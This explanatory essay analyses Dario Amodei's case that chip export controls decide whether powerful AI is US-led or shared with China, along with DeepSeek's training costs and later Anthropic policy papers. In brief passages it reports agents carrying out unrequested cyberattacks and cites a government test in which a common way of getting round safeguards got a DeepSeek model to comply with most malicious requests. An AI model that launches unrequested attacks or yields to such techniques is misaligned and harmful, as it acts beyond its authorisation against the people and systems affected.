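# Chip Export Controls and the Choice Between a US-Led and a Two-Power AI World: Dario Amodei's Argument and Its Critics

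## DeepSeek's releases and the US chip controls in January 2025

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, which ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it, to keep the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them out of China. On 29 January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, defended these controls in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. In the previous nine days, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones, apparently built for a few million dollars, and many people had concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that the controls will largely determine whether the world becomes "unipolar", with only the US and its allies having very powerful AI, or "bipolar", with China having it too. By very powerful AI he meant systems smarter than almost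 all humans at almost all things, which he thought would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

### Chips, training and running a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer combines with encoded text to predict what comes next. An AI chip, also called a GPU (graphics processing unit), is a processor that can do a huge number of the necessary multiplications at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the Washington think tank CSIS cites an estimate that Nvidia has 90 percent of the world market.

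During training, chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next word or fragment of a word (a "token") with the real one, and adjust the model's parameters to bring the prediction closer. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips processed a trillion tokens every 3.7 days and finished the main stage of training in under two months. Chips that share a job must constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. The first US export rules limited both speeds.

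Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computing power ("compute") per answer than training does, but every user adds to the total. DeepSeek had to stop accepting new users for a while after its sudden success. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it more likely that DeepSeek ran short of chips.

Until 2024, companies improved their models mainly by training them on more and more text, a stage called pretraining. In September of that year, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A reasoning model is pretrained like any other, then goes through a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a good result.

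DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out one version of the method, used for an experimental forerunner called R1-Zero. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model writes 16 answers. Simple automatic checks give each answer a reward for a correct result and for the proper layout. Each answer then gets a score relative to the other fifteen:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

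where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and std is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and the training makes text of the first kind more likely and text of the second kind less so. Nobody shows the model how to reason. Over the course of this training R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. R1 itself adds a few thousand worked examples and further rounds of training, partly to make the reasoning readable and to stop it from wandering between English and Chinese.

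### DeepSeek and the reception of R1

DeepSeek is an AI laboratory founded in 2023 and owned by High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng runs the laboratory and co-founded the fund. DeepSeek's link to High-Flyer explains how a company little known in the West had so much computing power. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* report that High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, before the US restricted them. Only four other Chinese companies, all big technology firms, had that many.

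DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and R1, which is V3 with reinforcement learning added, on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Amodei considered V3 the real innovation and thought people should have taken notice a month earlier, but R1 caught the public's attention. It performed about as well as o1, and DeepSeek published its weights for anyone to download and run. It also showed users its chain of thought, which o1 hid, and Amodei suspected that this accounted for much of the excitement. R1 was also cheaper to use. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, lists DeepSeek's price as $2.19 per million tokens of output, against $60 for o1.

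The most widely repeated figure was about $6 million. It comes from the V3 report, which multiplies 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, and states that this total excludes earlier research and experiments. Commentators dropped that caveat and compared the $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending, a comparison Amodei rejects. Much of the early commentary also suggested that demand for AI chips might collapse.

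By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free iPhone app in the US. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent in a single day, cutting the company's value by more than $600 billion, according to CSIS. Amodei called the fall "baffling", since companies had so far responded to cheaper training by spending more on it. The shares later recovered most of the loss. On 29 January OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it was reviewing signs of improper "distillation", meaning that DeepSeek may have trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's.

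### The controls up to January 2025

The first chip rules date from 7 October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, justified the rules by citing China's military modernisation, including its nuclear weapons, and its surveillance of its own citizens. Selling a listed chip to China now required a licence, and in most cases officials would presume that an application should be refused.

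The rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance. The score is the number of trillions of operations the chip does per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For example, a chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of the time, and its successor, the H100, met both thresholds.

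Nvidia therefore needed to lower only one of the two numbers, so it cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and the H800. CSIS reports that officials had expected a new design for China to take years, and did not know that Nvidia could turn a finished A100 into an A800 by blowing tiny electrical fuses on it (the H800 took some light re-engineering). Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap until October 2023. Over roughly that year, Nvidia's sales to China were more than $9 billion, not all of it for AI chips. DeepSeek reports that it trained V3 on H800s.

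The October 2023 revision dropped the link-speed test. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* explains, a chip was now controlled if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly performance per unit of chip area. The revision also covered the foreign branches of Chinese companies, so a firm headquartered in China could no longer take delivery through a subsidiary elsewhere.

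That ended legal sales of the H800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was an H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which made it poor for training models and good for running them. It stayed under the thresholds, so Nvidia could still sell it in January 2025. Amodei wanted it banned. Reasoning models made the H20 more useful than its weakness in training would suggest, because they use more computing for every answer and their reinforcement learning requires the model to write out huge numbers of attempts.

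The H100, H800 and H20 all belong to the generation that Nvidia calls Hopper. Their legal position was as follows:

| Chip | Difference from the H100 | Legal to sell to China without a licence, October 2022 to October 2023 | Legal to sell to China without a licence, from the October 2023 revision to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | – | No | No |
| H800 | Slower links between chips | Yes | No |
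| H20 | Fewer cores, fast memory | Not yet on the market | Yes |

The US does not manufacture these chips. A note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), puts the American share of world chip fabrication at 12 percent, and at zero for the most advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's chips. US controls apply to TSMC's factories through the foreign direct product rule. This rule covers a chip made abroad if the chip is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or if it comes from a plant in which a major component is such a product. The rule also requires that the seller know the chip is going to China. Only a handful of firms supply the design software and machines for advanced chips, and every high-end chip has some American connection, so the rule covers them all. It applies whoever designed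 the chip, so a Chinese company cannot lawfully avoid it by having TSMC make an equivalent chip to the company's own design.

The US has less control over chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography equipment, which prints the circuits, and the US had to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan to align their rules with its own. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records another round of controls in December 2024, which added high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on.

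Chips could still reach China through third countries. On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended licensing requirements for advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners of the US kept unrestricted access. China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced an effective ban, as before. All other countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could import chips up to a national cap, which Goujon and colleagues calculate at roughly 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027, and could get more through cloud companies that the US had vetted. H20s did not count towards the cap. The framework also restricted the export of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule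 that month.

### "Unipolar" and "bipolar"

Amodei took the terms "unipolar" and "bipolar" from international relations, where they describe how power is distributed among states. Scholars count the states that rank far above the rest when population, wealth, military strength and similar factors are considered together. The standard example of a bipolar system is the Cold War, when the US and the Soviet Union far outweighed every other state, and the years after the Soviet collapse in 1991 are the usual example of a unipolar one. Neither term implies who will prevail, and scholars have argued for decades over which arrangement is more peaceful.

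Amodei applies the terms to something narrower, the possession of very powerful AI. The single pole in his unipolar world is the United States together with its allies, which share the technology. A world could be unipolar in this sense even if China remained a great power by every ordinary measure, with its industry and armed forces intact. He also thinks a lead in AI might grow into a commanding lead in world affairs, but that is a separate claim that needs its own argument.

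### Had the controls failed?

R1 seemed to confirm the doubts of people who already questioned the controls, since a Chinese company without legal access to the best chips had matched OpenAI's new kind of model within about four months. Some went further and argued that the restrictions had helped China. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom CSIS quotes, said the US had "inadvertently spurred its innovation" by limiting China's access to chips. But Liang had said in July 2024 that the bans on advanced chips, not money, were DeepSeek's problem. Some in Washington also concluded from R1 that the controls should be stronger. Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls* reports that Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, suggested this at a Senate hearing that week.

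The dispute conflated two claims. The first was that the rules had not kept good chips out of China. CSIS concedes that this is partly true, because the H800 was legal for a year. For the same reason, V3 is better evidence about the flawed rules of 2022 than about those in force when DeepSeek trained it at the end of 2024. The second claim was that DeepSeek had shown large numbers of advanced chips to be unnecessary. CSIS and Goujon and colleagues both reject this, because developers elsewhere will adopt the same efficiency gains and use them to train larger models. Amodei agreed, and he also disputed the standard by which people were judging the controls. In his view, the test was whether they could keep China from getting millions of chips, since nobody had designed them to stop a few tens of thousands.

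## Amodei's argument step by step, and how Anthropic has restated it

Most of the January 2025 essay is about DeepSeek. The argument about the two worlds takes up a few paragraphs near the end, and one of its steps sits in a footnote. Amodei does not number his premises, but in order they run roughly as follows:

1. Better methods keep making a given level of performance cheaper. Companies spend the savings on smarter models, because a smarter model is worth so much more.
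2. Very powerful AI will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
3. Several American companies will "definitely" have that many chips.
4. China's own chips will not compete with American ones any time soon.
5. Only well-enforced export controls can keep China from getting millions of chips.
6. If China gets them, the world will be bipolar, and perhaps not balanced for long. China could put more talent, capital and focus into military uses of AI, and with its large industrial base it might take a commanding lead in everything.
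7. If China does not get them, the world will be unipolar, at least for a time. Since AI can help to build smarter AI, the US and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

He concludes that well-enforced controls are "the most important determinant" of which world comes about.

### From "the only thing" to "the most important determinant"

Amodei infers the second of these claims from the first. Since nothing except controls can stop China from acquiring chips by the million, he reasons, controls must do more than any other factor to decide which world comes about. If nothing else can keep the chips out, controls are necessary for a unipolar world, but it doesn't follow that the outcome depends on them more than on anything else.

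Export controls can prevent a bipolar world only if they can stop smugglers and middlemen from bringing China the millions of chips it would need. Amodei argues that smuggling gets harder with scale. He thinks a smuggler can hide $1 billion of trade but can hardly hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion, and that a million chips may also be physically difficult to smuggle.

Chips must also settle who has very powerful AI. Chinese laboratories would have to be good enough to use millions of chips, and DeepSeek's work supports Amodei here. But China must also have no way to very powerful AI without them, and theft is an obvious one, since a finished model is a set of files. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, on 5 February 2025, Amodei called it "quite challenging" to keep foreign states from stealing the most powerful models for two years. He added that running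 a stolen model is not that difficult, though using it to develop the next one is. (A thief would still need a great many chips to run the model on a national scale, so controls would keep some of their force.)

Even then, some other factor could matter more than controls. Suppose the world is unipolar only if China stays short of chips and also finds no other route:

$$P(\text{unipolar}) = c \times s$$

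Here $c$ is the probability that China stays short of chips, and $s$ is the probability that, if it does, it fails to get very powerful AI some other way. Amodei assumes that $c$ is 0 without controls. If good enforcement raises it to 0.6 and $s$ is 0.5, controls raise the chance of a unipolar world from 0 to 30 percent. If controls stay in place and $s$ ranges from 0.1, with poor security at American laboratories, to 0.9, with excellent security, the chance of a unipolar world ranges from 6 to 54 percent. In this invented case, security makes the bigger difference even though only controls can keep the chips out. Amodei may well think that the real numbers favour controls, but he doesn't argue for that.

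The argument would still mostly hold without some of its premises. The claim that companies reinvest their savings mainly answers the objection that DeepSeek had made millions of chips unnecessary. The claims about who would pull ahead explain why it matters which world comes about, but they have no bearing on what determines it.

The conclusion depends on the claim that very powerful AI needs millions of chips. If it needs only as many as a smuggler can move, even good controls will not stop China from building it. The conclusion also depends on the footnote about Chinese chips, because if Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, could supply millions of adequate ones, export controls would no longer be the only obstacle.

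Amodei's argument depends heavily on timing. He conceded to ChinaTalk that China will probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but called this "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would be 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030. A critic who expects a slower transition can therefore accept nearly every other premise and still reject the policy. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has published a case for loosening the controls if superintelligence is not imminent. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the debate changes if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power. By then, the controls might have hastened the development of an independent Chinese chip industry.

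There is also a tension between the two worlds and Amodei's own account of progress. A country either has very powerful AI or lacks it, in his scheme, but the scaling laws he starts from are smooth: more computing power in training gives steadily better results. And if better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about fourfold a year, which is his guess, a country short of chips arrives late. It is not shut out. With $r$ times less compute than its rival, and the same methods, it would trail by about

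$$t = \frac{\ln r}{\ln 4} \text{ years}$$

The delay would be six months with half the compute and 20 months with a tenth of it. These figures depend heavily on the guessed rate of improvement. At the 1.68-fold yearly improvement that Amodei's team estimated in 2020, a tenth of the compute would mean a delay of more than four years. At either rate, the "unipolar world" would be temporary.

### Hedges and the stated aim

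Amodei partly concedes this. He writes that it is "unclear" whether a unipolar world would last, and that there is "at least the possibility" of a durable advantage. He also writes that China "could" take a commanding lead in a bipolar world, and that closing loopholes quickly "may" keep it from getting millions of chips. He hedges mostly about the consequences and the prospects of enforcement, but not about the American supply of chips or about controls being the only barrier.

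In another footnote, Amodei says he wants to prevent China and other authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, but not to deny them the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life. He told ChinaTalk that both aims might be met if an American company ran the model on its own computers and sold access to it. A Chinese customer could then use it to develop a cancer drug or produce energy more efficiently, while the company would block questions about hydrogen bombs or how to find nuclear submarines.

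Anthropic does not sell to China in this way. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) that the company bars use of its Claude models from China. Since September 2025 it has also barred companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. Chhabra called well-intentioned Chinese entrepreneurs and consumers "another victim" of their own government's system, and urged Congress and the administration to consider similar limits for the whole industry. Separating AI's benefits from military power therefore remains a stated aim, and Anthropic so far has no working channel for providing those benefits to China.

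### The restatements of 2025

Amodei had made the case before R1 appeared. On 6 January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, published the op-ed *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in The Wall Street Journal. They predicted that AI would be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027, and called for strong export controls. The footnote on Chinese chips comes from this op-ed, where they argued that Huawei's best chips were much weaker than Nvidia's and that China might not be able to make enough of them.

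In the ChinaTalk interview, a week after the essay on DeepSeek, Amodei said the US could lead by two years at most. He wanted that lead partly for safety, because a US two years ahead could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, neither could stop without falling behind. He pointed out that rival American companies can at least come under the same law, but no such authority governs both the US and China.

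He was also fairly relaxed about Chinese companies that rent American chips in data centres abroad. He said the US could cut off rented chips at once, whereas a chip that has been sold can keep training new models. Still, he thought someone would eventually have to stop the practice at scale.

By 2 December 2025, when Chhabra testified, remote access had become a loophole to close. His version of the central claim is more careful than Amodei's. He calls advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The word "controllable" limits the claim. Chhabra grants that China has plenty of electricity and talent, neither of which Washington can do much about, and argues that it meaningfully lags only in computing power. A reader can accept this without believing that chips matter more than all other factors combined.

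Chhabra also added two competitions that the essay left out, one to spread AI systems around the world and one to adopt them at home. He warned that the US could build the best models and still lose if its economy and armed forces adopted them too slowly.

### January to May 2026

That same month Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei called this "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Within days he published an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Fortune (2026), it forecast that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, which moved the latest date he expected for it to early 2028. He again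 proposed chip controls as one of the remedies.

Anthropic restated the argument most fully in *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May and built on two imagined futures. The Decoder notes that it appeared during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip licences and access to cloud computing. Anthropic expects "transformative" AI to arrive by 2028 and still describes it as a country of geniuses in a data centre.

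| | Scenario one | Scenario two |
|---|---|---|
| US policy from 2026 | Tighter chip controls, action against distillation, faster adoption of AI | No action, or looser controls |
| Position of Chinese models in 2028 | 12 to 24 months behind, and falling further back | A few months behind |
| Use of AI | American systems underpin the world economy | China adopts AI faster at home and sells cheap, adequate systems abroad |
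| Cyber security | Democracies repair weaknesses and blunt Chinese intrusions | China's hackers gain access to more critical infrastructure |

Neither scenario is unipolar or bipolar in the sense Amodei used in January 2025. In scenario one, China gets in 2029 or 2030 what American companies release in 2028. In scenario two, the bad one, China is still slightly behind. Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at "at least several months", so scenario two looks much like a continuation of the present. The worry is that the same gap will matter more once the models are far more powerful.

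The range of 12 to 24 months fits both the ceiling that Amodei gave ChinaTalk and his fourfold rate. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stricter controls, the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which equates to about 21 months by the formula above. The company expects more than a fixed delay, because labs with more compute can run more experiments and so find better methods sooner.

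Anthropic gives two reasons why a lead of a year or two would matter. The first is military. Anthropic argues that when a model becomes better at finding software flaws or coordinating a swarm of drones, a government can use the new ability within weeks. The second is the safety argument from ChinaTalk, that companies in a close race will skip precautions and governments will hesitate to require them. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories already take fewer precautions. It cites a US government test in which a version of R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

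The paper divides the contest into four "fronts": model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. Anthropic ranks capability first but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and more widely. If so, power would depend less on chips than the 2025 essay assumed.

A bigger change is the place of distillation. In January 2025 Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had trained on American models' outputs. Chhabra accused Chinese laboratories of it in December. In May 2026 Anthropic named it as one of two ways in which they had kept up, the other being smuggled or rented American chips, and in July, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, it was blaming distillation for a rapidly closing gap. The paper accordingly asks Washington for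 three things:

- an end to smuggling, to the use of foreign data centres and to gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines;
- limits on Chinese access to American models, and a law making clear that large-scale distillation of this kind is illegal;
- help in selling American AI abroad.

If Chinese laboratories can copy much of a frontier model's ability by training on its answers, chip controls are no longer the only constraint on them. Anthropic replies that this process, called distillation, also needs a minimum amount of compute, so tighter chip controls would hamper both distillation and independent model development. That seems reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than Amodei made in 2025.

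### June to September 2026

In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that democracies form a coalition to share chips and chipmaking machines among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. He wrote that a country facing powerful AI with none of its own, or with AI even three years behind, might be like medieval swordsmen facing an army of US Marines from the Second World War. Three years is longer than any gap he had thought possible in February 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how much advantage a 12-month lead would give.

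On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI development. Amodei wrote that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies coordinate on limits, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) contrasts this with his position in January, when he considered a slowdown impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless.

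The lead over China makes Amodei's change of mind consistent with his older views. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the essay as saying that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, and that beyond that Chinese projects could overtake them. The essay applies to the whole industry the idea from the ChinaTalk interview of using six months of a two-year lead. Chip controls provide the time for this slowdown. Amodei expects his measures against China, if well executed, to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, which he now calls the period when AI matters most geopolitically. That extends the window to between 2029 and 2031.

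Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, calls the reasoning an "incomplete link chain". He argues that one country may lead in models while the other leads in robotics or manufacturing, and that an advantage matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. This objection is stronger against the later versions of the argument than against the original, because a lead measured in months is a less clear idea than sole possession of very powerful AI. The size of the lead depends on what one measures, and Anthropic still has to show which military or economic advantage a one-year lead would give.

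### The charge of commercial self-interest

Critics have long suspected that Amodei's recommendations for the US also benefit Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gathers several versions of the charge. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that Chinese open models are putting pressure on Anthropic in cost and performance, and that Amodei wants restrictions to protect its advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, thinks that talk of national survival turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and keeps competitors out. Americans have made the charge too, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who wrote that Amodei's case would "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Global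 Times also cites an Associated Press report that the company was preparing for a possible stock-market debut.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has warned about AI and asked for regulation even when this brought accusations of hype and "regulatory capture" (using rules to shut out competitors). He writes that the company tries to put caution ahead of speed and prudence ahead of profit. Chhabra cites its ban on Chinese-owned customers as evidence that it puts national security ahead of near-term profit. According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), Amodei also said that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor. If that is true, Anthropic has little business to protect from them.

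Amodei's record does not fit a purely commercial motive very well. He told ChinaTalk that he had argued for locking down the chip supply chain in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, before DeepSeek released V3 or R1. He also attacked the H200 sales of Nvidia, which Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) describes as a major investor in his company. The newer demands are harder to separate from Anthropic's business interests. A law against distillation would directly protect its main product, and the ban on Chinese-owned customers, whatever it costs in sales, also makes copying harder.

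Amodei's motives do not make his premises false, and outsiders can check some of those premises, such as how many chips Huawei makes or how far Chinese models trail. His motives matter more where he asks readers to take his word, as with his claim that Anthropic has not lost deals, or the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model he compared with DeepSeek's V3. He puts that cost at a few tens of millions of dollars and declines to give the exact number.

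## What DeepSeek's training cost does and does not show

Amodei's comparison of V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is his main reply to people who thought DeepSeek had made large numbers of chips unnecessary. He argues that training had been getting cheaper for years, and that V3 cost about what one should have expected by the end of 2024. The comparison is hard to check because Anthropic has published almost nothing about what Sonnet cost to train, though DeepSeek has described V3's cost in some detail.

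### What DeepSeek counted

DeepSeek's two papers, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and *DeepSeek-R1*, give the following chip-hours, all on H800s and all priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
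| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating worked examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The R1 figures came out only in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the paper. DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, and for about 80 more to train R1. This reasoning stage cost $294,000, which added only about 5 percent to the cost of training V3. Amodei was therefore right when he guessed in January that R1 was "probably very cheap" to make once V3 existed. The $294,000 figure made headlines, but The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* pointed out that it leaves out the much larger cost of V3, the model R1 was built on.

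Outsiders can check whether the V3 figure is plausible. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in a training run at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in use for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. With 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, well within what an H800 can do. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes a similar calculation by a different route and gets 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. It prices them at only $2.9 million, because it assumes cheaper chip time. Amodei also takes the $6 million at face value, though he notes that outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of tokens. If DeepSeek had used twice as many, the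 run would have cost twice as much.

The formula also shows that most of the saving came from V3's "mixture of experts" design, in which much of each layer consists of many small networks and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If every token had passed through all 671 billion parameters, the same run would have needed 18 times as many operations. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the more usual 16-bit ones, and scheduled data exchange between chips to overlap with calculation. Amodei calls the engineering innovations "genuine and impressive".

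The experiments that DeepSeek leaves out of the $5.576 million include "ablations", in which researchers change or remove one component to see what difference it makes. DeepSeek also tried out R1's method on a smaller model using A100 chips, and the table has no entry for those chips. In V3's cheap post-training stage, DeepSeek taught V3 some of its reasoning by distillation from a model in the R1 series, and the V3 total doesn't include the cost of making that model.

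The $2 an hour is a rental price, but DeepSeek did not rent the servers, as Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* notes. At about $20,000 a chip, the price implied by the estimate of DeepSeek's fleet that Amodei uses, the 2,048 chips in the V3 cluster would have cost about $41 million to buy, seven times the headline figure. The rental calculation is still a fair way to price one run, because the company could use the same chips for other work afterwards. But it does not measure how much money a newcomer would need to repeat what DeepSeek did.

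### The fleet and the company's spending

By January 2025 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis had reported that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, including H100s, H800s and H20s, some of which it could have got only by smuggling. Amodei could not confirm the number. He put the chips' cost at about $1 billion and guessed that the major American AI companies had two to three times as many. V3 was trained on about 4 percent of those 50,000 chips. If all of them had been as fast as H800s and able to work together, they could have trained V3 in under three days.

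In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked how Nvidia could expect such high revenue if leading models cost only $10 million to $100 million each. This is mainly because companies use their chips for much more than the final training run of a well-known model, including experiments, failed runs, unreleased models and serving users. A fair comparison is therefore between V3's $6 million and the cost of training one American model, or between DeepSeek's $1 billion fleet and what an American company has spent on chips. The popular comparison of $6 million with billions set the cost of training one model against a company's spending on chips.

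Amodei concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American laboratories. This seems about right for the period before R1, if the report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips is accurate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. DeepSeek's chips were supposedly worth $1 billion, but that sum covers several years of use, so the two figures are of the same order. For the third quarter of 2026 alone, the estimate for Anthropic is nearly $10 billion, about ten times the supposed value of DeepSeek's whole fleet in early 2025. Amodei had expected the gap in chips to "grow greatly" with the next generation of clusters and attributed this to export controls, but American companies' success in raising money must also have played a large part.

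### How fast training gets cheaper

A compute multiplier is the factor by which an improvement in method cuts the compute needed for a given result. In Amodei's example, a model that cost $10 million to train solves 40 percent of a set of coding tasks. With a twofold multiplier, a company can get the same score for $5 million, or spend the full $10 million on a better model. He writes that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and once in a while one of about 10. If the gains multiply together, one multiplier of 2 and four of 1.2 cut the compute needed about fourfold (2 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 4.1).

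Amodei's older yearly figure, 1.68, comes from a 2020 paper on image recognition, not language models, and his current figure, 4, is a guess. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI counted the operations that newer designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. The compute required had halved every 16 months, a yearly factor of 2^(12/16), or 1.68. Hernandez and Brown warned that they had few data points and did not know how far the trend would carry over to other tasks. Like DeepSeek, they counted the final training run but not development.

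Another result in the same paper is much closer to Amodei's guess. In machine translation, the compute needed for a fixed quality fell 61-fold in three years, or almost fourfold a year. But this compares just two systems, and the later one is the Transformer, the design that nearly all language models have used since. Advances that large are unlikely to come every few years.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured language models directly. They gathered results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on predicting standard texts, and fitted a scaling law in which better methods act like extra parameters and extra data. In simplified form:

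$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{g_N t})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{g_D t})^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the model's error in predicting text, $N$ and $D$ are again parameters and training tokens, and $t$ is the number of years since a base date. The other symbols are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. If $g_N$ is positive, a model of a given size performs like a larger model from an earlier year. If $g_D$ is positive, a model trained on a given amount of data performs like an earlier model trained on more. Since compute is proportional to $N \times D$, the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given error halves every $\ln 2/(g_N + g_D)$ years.

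"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" gives a best estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency a year. The 95 percent interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Amodei's estimate of 4-fold a year is inside that range, towards the fast end. The paper's estimate covers only pretraining, and including reinforcement learning and other later stages could justify a higher number for 2024.

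*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on whether algorithms improve at a steady rate. It attributes 72 percent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 compute levels, to the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer. Most of the rest comes from a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training text. Both changes save more compute in larger models, so part of what looks like continuous invention is the growing benefit of two old ideas. Both also predate the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a ten-year average that includes them is a poor guide to how much cheaper training became during 2024.

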